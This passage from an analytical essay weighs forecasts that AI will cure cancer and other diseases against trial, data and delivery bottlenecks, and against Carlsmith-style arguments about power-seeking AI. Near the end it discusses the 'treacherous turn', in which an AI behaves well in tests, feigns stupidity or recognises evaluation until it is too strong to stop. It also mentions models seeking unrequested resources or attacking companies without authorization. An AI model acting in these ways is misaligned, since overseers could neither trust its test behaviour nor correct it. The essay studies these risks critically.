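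The risk of someone using AI for mass killing comes mainly from individuals and small groups. Killing huge numbers of people takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two rarely go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. One exception was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, but even it couldn't make a contagious weapon. Amodei fears that AI will give a disturbed loner the ability of a trained virologist.

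Good behavior by nearly everyone may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a billion people can use a capable system and one in ten million of them would try to kill millions if it were easy. That is 100 people, and safeguards that stopped 99% of them would still leave one.

Amodei thinks the objection may be true that most people who want to make a biological weapon would lack the patience for months of laboratory work or be afraid of infecting themselves, but he would rather not rely on it. His company runs a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. For some models, the filter makes up nearly 5% of the cost of answering users, which a competitor could save by not running one.

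Amodei worries more about misuse for seizing power. The people who might do this are already quite capable. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some refuse to do the worst things. An army of obedient drones wouldn't refuse. AI could also read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democratic governments, other undemocratic states with large data centers, and AI companies. His company competes with Chinese developers and supplies the American military, which is a reason not to put too much weight on the order, though he does include his own industry.

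A system with good values of its own might refuse to help either the loner or the dictator. In this way, the first assumption, if true, would make the second less important. But a system that can overrule its owner for good reasons can also do so for bad ones, and people would then struggle to correct it.

A dictator could also use a superintelligence to cure diseases such as cancer, both for personal benefit and because curing the public would be popular. But if no one could ever end the dictator's rule, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe despite having the cures.

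### A cure that one patient in five has received

Well-meaning people can also fail to deliver a benefit that already exists. Hepatitis C is a viral infection that can destroy the liver. For about a decade, doctors have had pills that cure more than 95% of patients, usually within three months. Yet the World Health Organization's *Global hepatitis report 2024* estimates that by the end of 2022, only 36% of infected people had been diagnosed and 20% had been treated. The disease killed roughly 240,000 people that year.

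Price explains part of this. One of the first of these drugs went on sale in the United States at $84,000 a course, though generic versions now cost less than $100 in some countries. But a low price doesn't help people who don't know they are ill, and the infection often causes no symptoms for years. To find them, somebody has to pay for tests and for staff to carry them out.

Egypt did this. The organization reported in 2023 that the country had diagnosed 87% of its hepatitis C patients and treated 93% of those, or about 81% of all patients. Egypt had the same medicine as other countries, but its government also decided to test most of the adult population.

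Amodei thinks new treatments usually reach the people who need them, and he cites the campaigns that eradicated smallpox and have nearly eradicated polio. The long record supports him. A 2024 study led by the World Health Organization estimated that vaccines had saved 154 million lives in fifty years. Even for hepatitis C, more than 12 million people have been treated. But delivery can take a very long time. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the disease was not eradicated until about 180 years later.

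A superintelligence might shorten such delays by designing a cheaper test or planning a better campaign. It would speed up delivery most where patients or governments can pay, or where leaders gain support by supplying the treatment. In those conditions, we can reasonably expect that people will use a new medical ability and that most patients will eventually benefit, but we have much less reason to expect that everyone will benefit within ten years.

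Vaccines and antibiotics have no goals, so we can't use the record of medicine to predict what a system with goals of its own would do. Greater intelligence could help a system that already cared about people understand what is good for them, and perhaps lead it to care about more of them. But if the system didn't care about people, greater intelligence would make it better at getting whatever it wanted.

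## What would a superintelligence need, besides intelligence, to cure diseases?

Suppose developers build a superintelligence whose goal really is to cure cancer. It would still need tumors to study, laboratories, patients willing to take an untested drug, and time to see whether those patients get better. How fast it could produce cures would depend on how scarce these things are.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most detailed case for fast cures. He calls his predictions guesses that could easily be wrong, but he gives reasons for each step, so we can judge how strong each one is.

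### Pilots without planes

Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots, the benefit of adding one more, is then low. Amodei thinks we should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

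He lists several limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data may be missing, people have laws and habits, and nobody can get around the laws of physics. Some systems are also chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until prediction fails. If the errors double every day, for example, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

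Because of these limits, Amodei doesn't expect AI to solve everything within days, but he still expects it to contribute substantially. He thinks the limits will hold AI back at first and matter less as it finds ways around them. For instance, it might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn only from live animals.

In biology, he thinks the way around the limits is through major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Roughly one is made each year, and he credits them with more than half of all progress in the field. They make up for poor data because they are so precise. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years depends on his guess that powerful AI could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold.

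He has several reasons for choosing a factor of ten. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often had little money, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than resources. Finally, most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could work on them at once.

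He is very skeptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and however clever researchers are, they still have to build equipment and repeat experiments a certain number of times.

If he is right, new cancer cases and cancer deaths could each fall by 95% or more, though some rare cancers might persist. He expects Alzheimer's disease to become preventable, but thinks existing damage may be very hard to reverse. His 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, so building it later would also delay the cures.

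### Where the factor of ten comes from

Amodei's observations are decent evidence that talent matters, but they have other explanations. The same people may keep making discoveries because an early success brings them money, staff and good students. Discoveries that look overdue in hindsight are also easy to find, while nobody keeps a list of the equally promising ideas that researchers pursued for 25 years without result. Amodei also says that a lack of support from other scientists often delays good ideas, citing mRNA vaccines. A virtual biologist would need that support too.

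The arithmetic depends on how the rest of biology responds. Suppose that major discoveries account for exactly half of all progress, and that AI makes them ten times as fast but speeds up nothing else. Progress as a whole would then be

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast

At that rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take about 9 to 18 years. For it to take 5 to 10 years, everything else would have to become ten times as fast too. Amodei says everything else mostly follows from the major discoveries. That may be true, but it can follow slowly. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR to cut DNA wherever they chose, but regulators did not approve a treatment based on it until late 2023.

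### Too many scientists for the benches

Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, argues in effect that medicine already has plenty of intelligence. She writes that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020. Yet she thinks this has made little difference to cancer deaths, and that the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed flat for decades. When her father fell ill with esophageal cancer, the five-year survival rate listed in a medical journal was 20%, and fourteen years later it was 21.9%.

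Some of this evidence is weak. The 73-day figure comes from a forecast that the physician Peter Densen published in 2011, not from a measurement. New drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have roughly doubled, from about 22 a year in 2006 to 2010 to about 49 a year in 2020 to 2024. The US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. Esophageal cancer has one of the worst prognoses, and patients with many other cancers have gained more.

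Even after these corrections, the number of new treatments has grown far more slowly than the medical literature. But more papers don't mean more intelligence, and Amodei could reply that he never expected papers to help much, since he thinks that roughly one discovery a year accounts for most of the progress.

Javorsky makes another point that Amodei would find harder to answer. She says in the Center for Humane Technology podcast that there are already more scientists than anyone can supply with lab benches and pipettes. If trained biologists are waiting for equipment, a million virtual biologists would have to wait too. Amodei suggests that AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each one. That would get more out of scarce equipment, but it is no particular reason to expect a tenfold gain.

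Javorsky also compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion she gives as projected private spending on building superintelligence in 2026. The institute funds most fundamental cancer research in the United States, and its budget is about 1.3% of that projected spending. The comparison leaves out what drug companies spend on cancer, and investors who lost interest in AI would not necessarily put their money into cancer research. But if medicine lacks laboratory benches, a small share of the money going into AI would buy a lot of them.

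### Data that nobody has collected

Javorsky says that AI does well when it has complete rules, as in chess, or plenty of good data, and that biology has neither. Cells obey the laws of physics, but she says computers covering the Earth couldn't use those laws to simulate even a minute of one person's biology.

The lack of rules may not matter much if the data are good enough. AlphaFold did better than decades of physics modeling because it could learn from a large public collection of protein shapes that researchers had already measured. So both objections largely depend on whether anyone has comparable data about the rest of the body.

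The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks a superintelligence would need far more medical data than anyone has. In *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, he points out that image generators learned from billions of pictures, not only from articles about art. An AI that had read every medical paper would still lack the equivalent of those pictures, which is detailed measurements from people of many ages, ancestries and medical histories. Miller guesses that we have about 0.01% of the data needed to cure aging. Collecting the rest would require the consent of millions of people.

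He adds that feedback from the body is slow. A chatbot user can often judge an answer within seconds, but a treatment's side effects may take decades to appear.

A commenter replied that a superintelligence could produce its own data. It could run trillions of tiny experiments on chips, or study zebrafish engineered to develop cancer within two to four weeks. It could also test repairs on some of the more than 20,000 bodies donated to science each year. Miller answered that this would sound wildly speculative to anyone in biomedical research, and that we don't have the data to run so many experiments.

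The commenter seems right that an AI can run experiments before it has the data, since experiments are how people get data. Amodei similarly says that his virtual biologist would do more than analyze data others have collected. But what researchers learn from experiments on fish is mainly about fish. Researchers have cured many cancers in mice with drugs that later failed in people, and they found out which drugs would fail by giving them to people. The commenter's proposal would therefore produce more candidate treatments but would not remove the need for human trials.

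Cancer is harder still to cure because it changes during treatment. Suppose a tumor has a billion cells and one in ten million resists a drug. The drug kills all but 100 cells, and the tumor grows back from those. If resisting a second drug requires a separate and equally rare mutation, only about one cell in 100 trillion resists both, so the tumor probably has none. Doctors already combine drugs for this reason, and an AI that found better combinations would be very useful. But 100 drugs make 4,950 pairs to choose from. Javorsky also notes that different parts of one tumor can behave differently, so a pair that works on one part may fail on another.

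Fidji Simo, a cofounder of the health-data company ChronicleBio, expects AI to make significant progress on cancer because decades of investment have produced large collections of genetic data, images and patient records. According to Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*, she thinks the right data don't yet exist for many complex chronic diseases, and that in many areas this holds medicine back more than regulation does. Her company works on collecting such data, so she has an interest in promoting this view, but the view is consistent with AlphaFold's success. It suggests that AI could help cure some diseases long before others.

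Other scientists doubt that current models understand much biology. The computational biologist Steven Salzberg, in *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, complains that papers on AI models of DNA offer no insights into human biology and that nobody has independently verified the models' predictions. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, wants more models that each predict one thing. Angelo (2026) quotes him as saying that people are still "like a toddler in the language of biology". A superintelligence would by definition be far better than existing tools at using whatever data it had, so these complaints count more against the claim that today's tools show cures are close than against the claim that a superintelligence could find them.

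### From twelve years to 8.4

However quickly an AI discovers a drug, someone still has to test it on people. Suppose that discovering a drug takes 4 years and testing it takes 8. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total is

4/10 + 8 = 8.4 years

Suppose a new treatment takes 12 years to reach patients, 4 for discovery and 8 for testing. If a superintelligence made discovery ten times as fast, the total would fall to 8.4 years, or 30% less. Even if discovery took no time at all, patients would wait 8 years. Making the whole process ten times as fast would mean finishing it in 1.2 years, which would leave less than ten months for testing.

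In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He warns that without reform, AI will "simply jam or overload this system".

Slow trials don't refute his forecast by themselves, because many drugs can go through trials at the same time. If an AI discovered a hundred excellent drugs in its first year, they could all reach patients in the ninth, and a great deal of progress would arrive at once. The trouble comes when researchers have to learn from one trial before they can design the next drug. Amodei allows for "a few tries". Three tries in a row, at 8.4 years each, take about 25 years. If testing took one year instead of eight, three tries would take

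3 × (0.4 + 1) = 4.2 years

In his 2024 essay, Amodei assumes delays of about one year per drug, so his forecast requires either very fast trials or drugs that mostly work the first time.

Speeding up the paperwork would help only a little. According to Constantin, Anthropic's founders told investors that their technology can cut the time to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". If that saves three months, the total time falls from 8.4 years to 8.15.

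### What would have to change in trials

Amodei's best argument for faster trials is that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large study to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that worked extremely well would need a much smaller study.

A standard formula shows how much smaller. Let *x* be the share of patients who survive without the new drug and *y* the share who survive with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group in the trial needs about

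7.85 × [*x*(1 − *x*) + *y*(1 − *y*)] / (*y* − *x*)² patients

A trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to detect that a drug raises survival from 50% to 55%, but only about 17 if the drug raises it from 50% to 90%.

But a small trial can still take years. If researchers want to know whether patients are alive after five years, a trial of 17 patients takes as long as a trial of 1,560. They could quickly show that an excellent drug works against a cancer that usually kills within months, but they would need much longer for a cancer that often comes back after several years.

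Small trials also miss rare side effects. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 1,000. In a trial that gives it to 17 patients, the chance of seeing a death from the drug is about 1.7%, and researchers would have to treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Someone dying of cancer would accept that risk, but a healthy person taking a pill every day to prevent Alzheimer's might not. Preventive drugs are a large part of what Amodei predicts.

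He thinks regulators should have approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in about two months instead of nine. The vaccines worked very well, but their trials still involved tens of thousands of volunteers. The virus was spreading so quickly that enough unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months for researchers to get an answer. With most other diseases, they would have to wait longer.

In a 2026 essay, Amodei suggests that AI models could replace some tests on animals and people by predicting how a drug moves through the body, which doses to try and whether it is toxic. He also suggests "synthetic" control groups, which use existing data so that trials need fewer new participants. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept such methods, so that nobody has to wait once the methods work. This seems sensible, and it would do little harm if the methods never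 worked.

Wider use of surrogate endpoints could save more time than any other reform. These are outcomes researchers can measure early, such as whether a tumor shrinks, and use in place of outcomes patients care about, such as whether they live longer. Like other proxies, they can fail. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers finally compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

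Testing preventive treatments depends heavily on surrogates, which are measurements used in place of the disease itself. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, says that cancer, heart disease and diseases such as Alzheimer's develop for about two decades before symptoms appear. He is hopeful about a blood test called p-tau217, which can reveal a risk of Alzheimer's many years in advance and could also track whether a treatment is working. If lowering the test result reliably prevented the disease, a trial might take a year or two, but researchers have to follow some patients for much longer to find out whether it does. Amodei recognizes a version of this problem when he says that even if people doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it by then.

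A superintelligence might find a way around this that nobody has thought of, perhaps by simulating patients well enough to replace most trials. But regulators would need evidence that the simulations were accurate, and the obvious way to get it is to compare their predictions with what happens to real patients.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The tracker also gives FDA figures for how drugs of all kinds fare in trials. The last column multiplies together the shares of drugs that advance at each stage.

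| Phase | People | Usual length | Share that move on | Chance of getting through this and all later phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safety and dose) | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | 6% to 7% |
| 2 (signs that it works) | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 8% to 10% |
| 3 (comparison with the alternative) | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | 25% to 30% |

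At these rates, a company has to start trials of about 15 drugs to get one through. If AI supplied ten times as many candidates of the same quality, ten times as many patients would have to volunteer. AI would do much more good by raising the success rate. If 80% of drugs passed each phase, about half would get through all three, and a company would need only about two candidates per success.

Researchers have to test a candidate in cells and animals before phase 1. A newly designed protein may stick to its target and still do nothing useful, or the immune system may attack it. If more of an AI's designs stuck to their targets, researchers would save some laboratory work, but the clinical trials would take just as long.

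Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is well past these early tests. AI helped find both the drug and the protein it acts on. The disease gradually scars the lungs and usually kills patients within several years. In a phase 2 trial of 71 people, the 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air after twelve weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20 milliliters. This is encouraging because patients normally get steadily worse, but the groups were very small and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

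The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. The FDA is expected to decide on it in early 2027. In a phase 2 trial of 259 people, about two thirds of those on the two highest doses improved by at least 75% within twelve weeks, compared with 6% of those on a placebo. Psoriasis shows on the skin, so doctors could see the results within weeks, which they can't do with most cancers. Zasocitinib controls psoriasis but doesn't cure it. People disagree about whether to call it an AI drug, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

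Other candidates have failed. The tracker mentions one that its developers dropped in phase 1 and another that failed an early phase 2 trial. Most drugs fail, so a few failures or successes don't show whether AI has improved the odds.

The evidence for AI is better in diagnosis. Topol thinks the specifics of how AI will transform medicine "remain vague", but he describes a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women having mammograms. Radiologists who used AI found about 30% more breast cancers than radiologists who didn't. In 40 other trials, AI helped doctors find over 20% more polyps and similar growths during colonoscopies. Finding the extra breast cancers will probably help some of the women live longer, but only because surgery and drugs to treat them already exist. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, so the 30% increase in detection doesn't imply an equal increase in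 lives saved.

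## Are hopes and fears held to the same standard of proof?

Drug regulators don't accept a maker's confidence as evidence that a drug works. We can treat forecasts about AI the same way, whether they predict the end of disease or the end of humanity. For each forecast, we can work out which assumptions it depends on and check whether anyone has given reasons to believe them.

The promise that AI will end disease by some date depends on four premises:

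- Capability: the AI is able enough to find the cures.
- Direction: it uses that ability for people's good, because of its own goals or because of the people who control it.
- Biology: experiments and clinical trials produce results in time.
- Delivery: patients get the treatments.

The chance that all four hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first holds, and so on. Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 90%, 75%, 50% and 80%. The chance of cures on time is then

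0.9 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 27%

Leaving out direction amounts to giving it a 100% chance, which raises the total to 36%. Amodei could not consistently do this, since he put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%.

### Five promises

Two of the best-known promises are Amodei's video for Anthropic's investors and a letter from the company's seven founders, which Anthropic published with its stock market filing in October 2026. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, describes a smooth passage to superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, told the television program *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within about a decade. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in 2023. The table lists the support each offers for the four premises.

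| Promise | Capability | Direction | Biology | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's video | Taken for granted | "If we do this right" | Promised in under ten years | Taken for granted |
| Founders' letter | Early discoveries made with Claude | "If managed well" | Called possible | Work with the World Health Organization |
| Altman | Recent progress in AI | First task to complete | Hoped for | Second task to complete |
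| Hassabis | AlphaFold | Discussed as a separate risk | Thought possible in about a decade | Taken for granted |
| Andreessen | What human intelligence has achieved | Machines want nothing | New medicines expected | Sellers profit by serving everyone |

They differ most over direction. Amodei says unconditionally in the video that the diseases "will be relics of the past". In another sentence, he says we can create an age of miracles "if we do this right". The second premise rests entirely on that condition, which leaves open how likely anyone is to do it right. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) transcribes a further remark, that the company that "gets the risks right" will be the one society trusts to build the benefits, but a company can win the public's trust without having aligned its system.

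Anthropic's founders are more careful. They write that AI is "potentially curing" diseases, and Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes their admission that preventing AI's harms is "to some degree in tension" with the incentives of a for-profit company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives us some reason to trust the people in charge of the system, but it is not evidence that the system will have the goals they intend.

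Altman says the first step is to solve the alignment problem and the second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Acknowledging this unfinished work is more candid than leaving it out, but listing the tasks doesn't show that anyone will complete them. Hassabis said in his interview that he worried about bad actors and about keeping control of more autonomous systems, but he raised these as dangers of AI in general, not as problems that must be solved for AI to end disease.

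Only Andreessen argues that directing AI toward good goals takes no special work. He thinks AI is code that people own and control. Because it isn't alive, he says, it doesn't want anything, and the idea that it will decide to kill us is a "superstitious handwave". But a robot fetching coffee can run over a cat without being alive, if it chooses actions that serve a goal that doesn't include the cat. Andreessen also assumes that people will control such systems, which is the question at issue. In 2026, several models attacked real companies without authorization.

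Andreessen also argues that the benefits will reach people, because the owner of a valuable technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. The hepatitis C drugs partly support this, since their price later fell steeply in some countries. But most patients were still untreated about nine years after the first of those drugs went on sale, so his argument supports a long-run promise better than a ten-year one.

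### What the doctors objected to

Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, replied to the video that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. Topol also called it impossible, though he described himself as very optimistic about what AI can do for health. Ricks, of Eli Lilly, thought it would be amazing but was "not likely". He said that biology is still largely unknown and that randomized trials on people take the most time. He expects steady, incremental progress.

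The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, collected these last two replies and many others in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026). There, Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a cancer drug company, points out that a drug entering trials today will reach patients in the 2030s. He thinks a more realistic hope is to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease, like HIV. Another poster estimates that we have data for less than 1% of biology. A third says that the 20 most recently approved drugs took a median of 10 years from their first use in a person to approval, and a mean of 14. If that is right and nothing speeds up, about half of the drugs that entered trials on the day of the video and eventually succeeded would miss Amodei's deadline, and a larger share of drugs not yet discovered would miss it.

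Marcus picked replies that agreed with him, so we can't infer from them what most doctors think. Several people also unfairly compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who went to prison for fraud. Holmes misled investors about what her company's technology could already do, whereas Amodei made a forecast, which needs good reasons behind it but not a finished product.

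Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such projections "complete BS". Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Leiden said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms on analyzing 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a viable drug. This is useful evidence about the AI firms of recent years, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than their systems.

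Nearly all of these objections concern biology. None of the doctors Marcus quotes asks whether the AI would pursue cures, or what else it might do. They seem to imagine the AI as a very good tool, which would give them no reason to ask about its goals. So the critics of the promise, like its supporters, mostly leave out the premise that the AI would pursue cures.

### Why direction drops out

One explanation, for which there is good evidence, is that people drop the conditions when they repeat a claim. Amodei introduced his 2024 essay as a sketch of what the world might look like if everything goes right. Marcus reproduces a post, viewed about 2.45 million times, about the 2026 video. It announced that Amodei expected cures for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness in under ten years. The post leaves out both "I think" and "if we do this right".

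Amodei dropped some conditions himself. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compares the video with his essay, which discussed better treatments for heart disease and emphasized preventing Alzheimer's, not reversing it. In the video, he made the same promise about all four diseases. He also counted the essay's 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. If it arrived three years after the video, the work would finish between 2034 and 2039, and only the early part of that range is within a decade of the video. Perhaps he expects powerful AI almost immediately, but then the promise depends on that forecast too.

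Another explanation is that people extend their experience of narrow tools to superintelligence. AlphaFold needs no direction of its own, because a researcher decides what to do with its results. Shrivastav reports that Hassabis cites its predictions of more than 200 million protein structures as a sign of how much AI could speed up science. That is a fair argument about capability, but AlphaFold makes no plans, so its success can't show that a system that does make plans will have good ones. People do argue from AlphaFold to the end of disease, but it is only a conjecture that this habit explains why they forget about direction.

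AI companies also have a financial interest in promoting the benefits of AI. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism* cited a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was telling potential investors its work in health and biology would improve public feeling about AI. A few days later, Amodei conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" and said that the best answer to critics was "actually curing cancer" and other diseases, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). Anthropic later raised a record $81.3 billion from its stock market listing.

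Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the law requires companies to describe risks to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot", because the company wants to sound as normal as possible.

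There is good evidence that Anthropic has a commercial reason to talk about cures. It is harder to show that this reason produced the forecast, because Amodei made much the same one in 2024, although his company was raising private investment then too. He was also open, when the shares began trading, that a good outcome depends on safety work. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes him saying that there is "a gigantic difference" between how AI will go with little attention to safety and how it will go with an obsession with it. But even if safety work makes that much difference, it may not be enough.

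People also dismiss fears about AI by pointing to financial motives. Andreessen writes that some of those who warn about AI are paid to be doomers, and his own firm invests in AI companies. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, we would have to reject the claims of both sides. It is better to treat a motive as a reason to check the argument more carefully.

A last explanation is that people judge AI by past technology. Andreessen says that new technologies have regularly set off panics, and that AI is the latest case. Vaccines and electricity had no goals, so people could predict their benefits without assuming anything about what they would aim for. His own words are evidence that he reasons this way, but we can only guess how many other optimists do.

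The record of past technologies gives little support to the most hopeful predictions about AI. Past technologies, such as Jenner's vaccine, took a long time to reach everyone. If AI is like them, we have some reason to expect it to turn out well, but hardly any to expect it to end several major diseases in a decade. If AI is different enough to do that, the record is a poor guide to whether it will be safe, so optimists who predict such cures can't judge its risks as if it were an ordinary technology. Turner sometimes finds it plausible that AI is a normal technology, but he points out that in Anthropic's filing, the company is asking investors to believe in something that could cure diseases or create biological weapons, and strengthen democracies or dictatorships.

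### Six premises for catastrophe

Carlsmith set out the case for catastrophe in a similar way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave six premises about what would happen by 2070 and assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
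| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

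Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith doesn't assume the premises are independent, the mistake that made our earlier list of ten conditions so misleading. But he offers the numbers as personal judgments, and by 2022 he had raised his total to more than 10%. Someone who gave every premise 90% would get 53%, so the list can't settle the question without arguments for the individual numbers.

Setting the argument out as premises does force people to say where they disagree. Andreessen would reject the third premise, because he thinks machines don't want anything. Someone who trusts governments to step in after the first disasters could accept the first four and reject the fifth. The third and fourth premises are about what a superintelligence would aim for, which people who promise cures tend to mention only in an "if" clause.

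Comparing a long report with a video for investors doesn't fairly show that pessimists argue more carefully than optimists. The 2024 essay gives reasons for nearly every step in its forecast about biology. On each side, the claims that spread furthest have the least support. Coxon's post that AI "could kill us all" offers no more argument than the video's line about relics of the past.

Amodei complains that pessimists who think training will inevitably produce power-seeking mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. He adds that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. This is a strong objection to anyone who is certain of doom, but a much weaker one to Carlsmith, who put the chance at 5% and said which steps he was unsure about. It also applies to Amodei's own forecast of a tenfold increase in the rate of major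 discoveries, which is a neat story about biology that doctors working in the field have objected to.

As we saw, Thorstad thinks pessimists slide from the claim that power is useful to the claim that humans would permanently lose control. He thinks the second claim is much stronger and so needs much stronger support, which he doesn't find in the existing arguments.

He is right that stronger claims need stronger support, but this should apply to hopes as well as fears. Pessimists need much less evidence to show that AI has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe than to show that it will cause one. Likewise, optimists need much less evidence to say that AI might help cure some cancers than to say that cancer will be gone in ten years. "Everyone dies" and "relics of the past" are about equally strong claims, and nobody has given enough evidence for either.

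### Forecasts that nobody can check afterwards

Andreessen calls the fear of AI killing everyone unscientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" The promise of cures is easy to test, since anyone alive in November 2036 can look up how many people still die of cancer. But nobody could confirm a forecast of human extinction, because if it came true, no one would be left.

Both forecasts, however, have consequences that we can check earlier. If AI is going to end cancer within a decade, drugs designed with its help should soon start passing trials much more often than other drugs. If pessimists are right about power-seeking, capable systems should start acquiring resources nobody told them to get. Omohundro predicted this in 2007, and Mythos 5's search for cryptocurrency in 2026 is some evidence for it, but the model sought very little money, and its testers had asked it to carry out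 a cyberattack. A better test would be whether models seek resources this way during ordinary work, where Anthropic has found almost no serious cases.

### If good behavior proves nothing

One argument for danger seems to rule out any reassuring evidence. Suppose developers keep an AI in a sealed simulation, and it behaves well in a thousand tests. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that a clever system with bad goals would also behave well until it was too strong to stop. He called this change in behavior the treacherous turn.

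The legal scholar Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument to one in the philosophy of religion. Critics of religion point to suffering that seems pointless, such as a deer dying in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. They argue that a good and all-powerful god wouldn't allow pointless suffering, so there is probably no such god. Skeptical theists, who believe in God but doubt our ability to understand God's reasons, reply that people know too little to tell whether any suffering is pointless. Both they and Bostrom argue that when a mind far beyond ours is involved, we can't infer how things are from how they seem.

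Danaher is mainly interested in what else people have to accept once they make this move. Suppose a skeptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. For all the theist knows, this suffering also serves some greater good, so it becomes unclear whether to help. Bostrom's warning similarly extends to systems that seem stupid, because a clever system could pretend to be stupid. In 2015, Danaher asked whether a self-driving car or Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz, might already be dangerous and waiting to act.

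Danaher sees two opposite ways to respond to this suspicion. We could call it absurd and conclude that something is wrong with Bostrom's argument. Similarly, Hume showed that we can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it always has, yet we sensibly carry on as if it will. Or we could accept the suspicion, in which case people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. Danaher thinks the debate has an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning that people give a great deal of weight to things that are merely possible, though he doesn't deny that AI could be dangerous.

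The comparison with the sunrise isn't quite fair to Bostrom, because a system with bad goals would have a reason to pass its tests, while the sun has no motives. The possibility that a system would behave well only while being tested also looks less far-fetched than it did in 2015, now that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better or just recognize that they are being tested.

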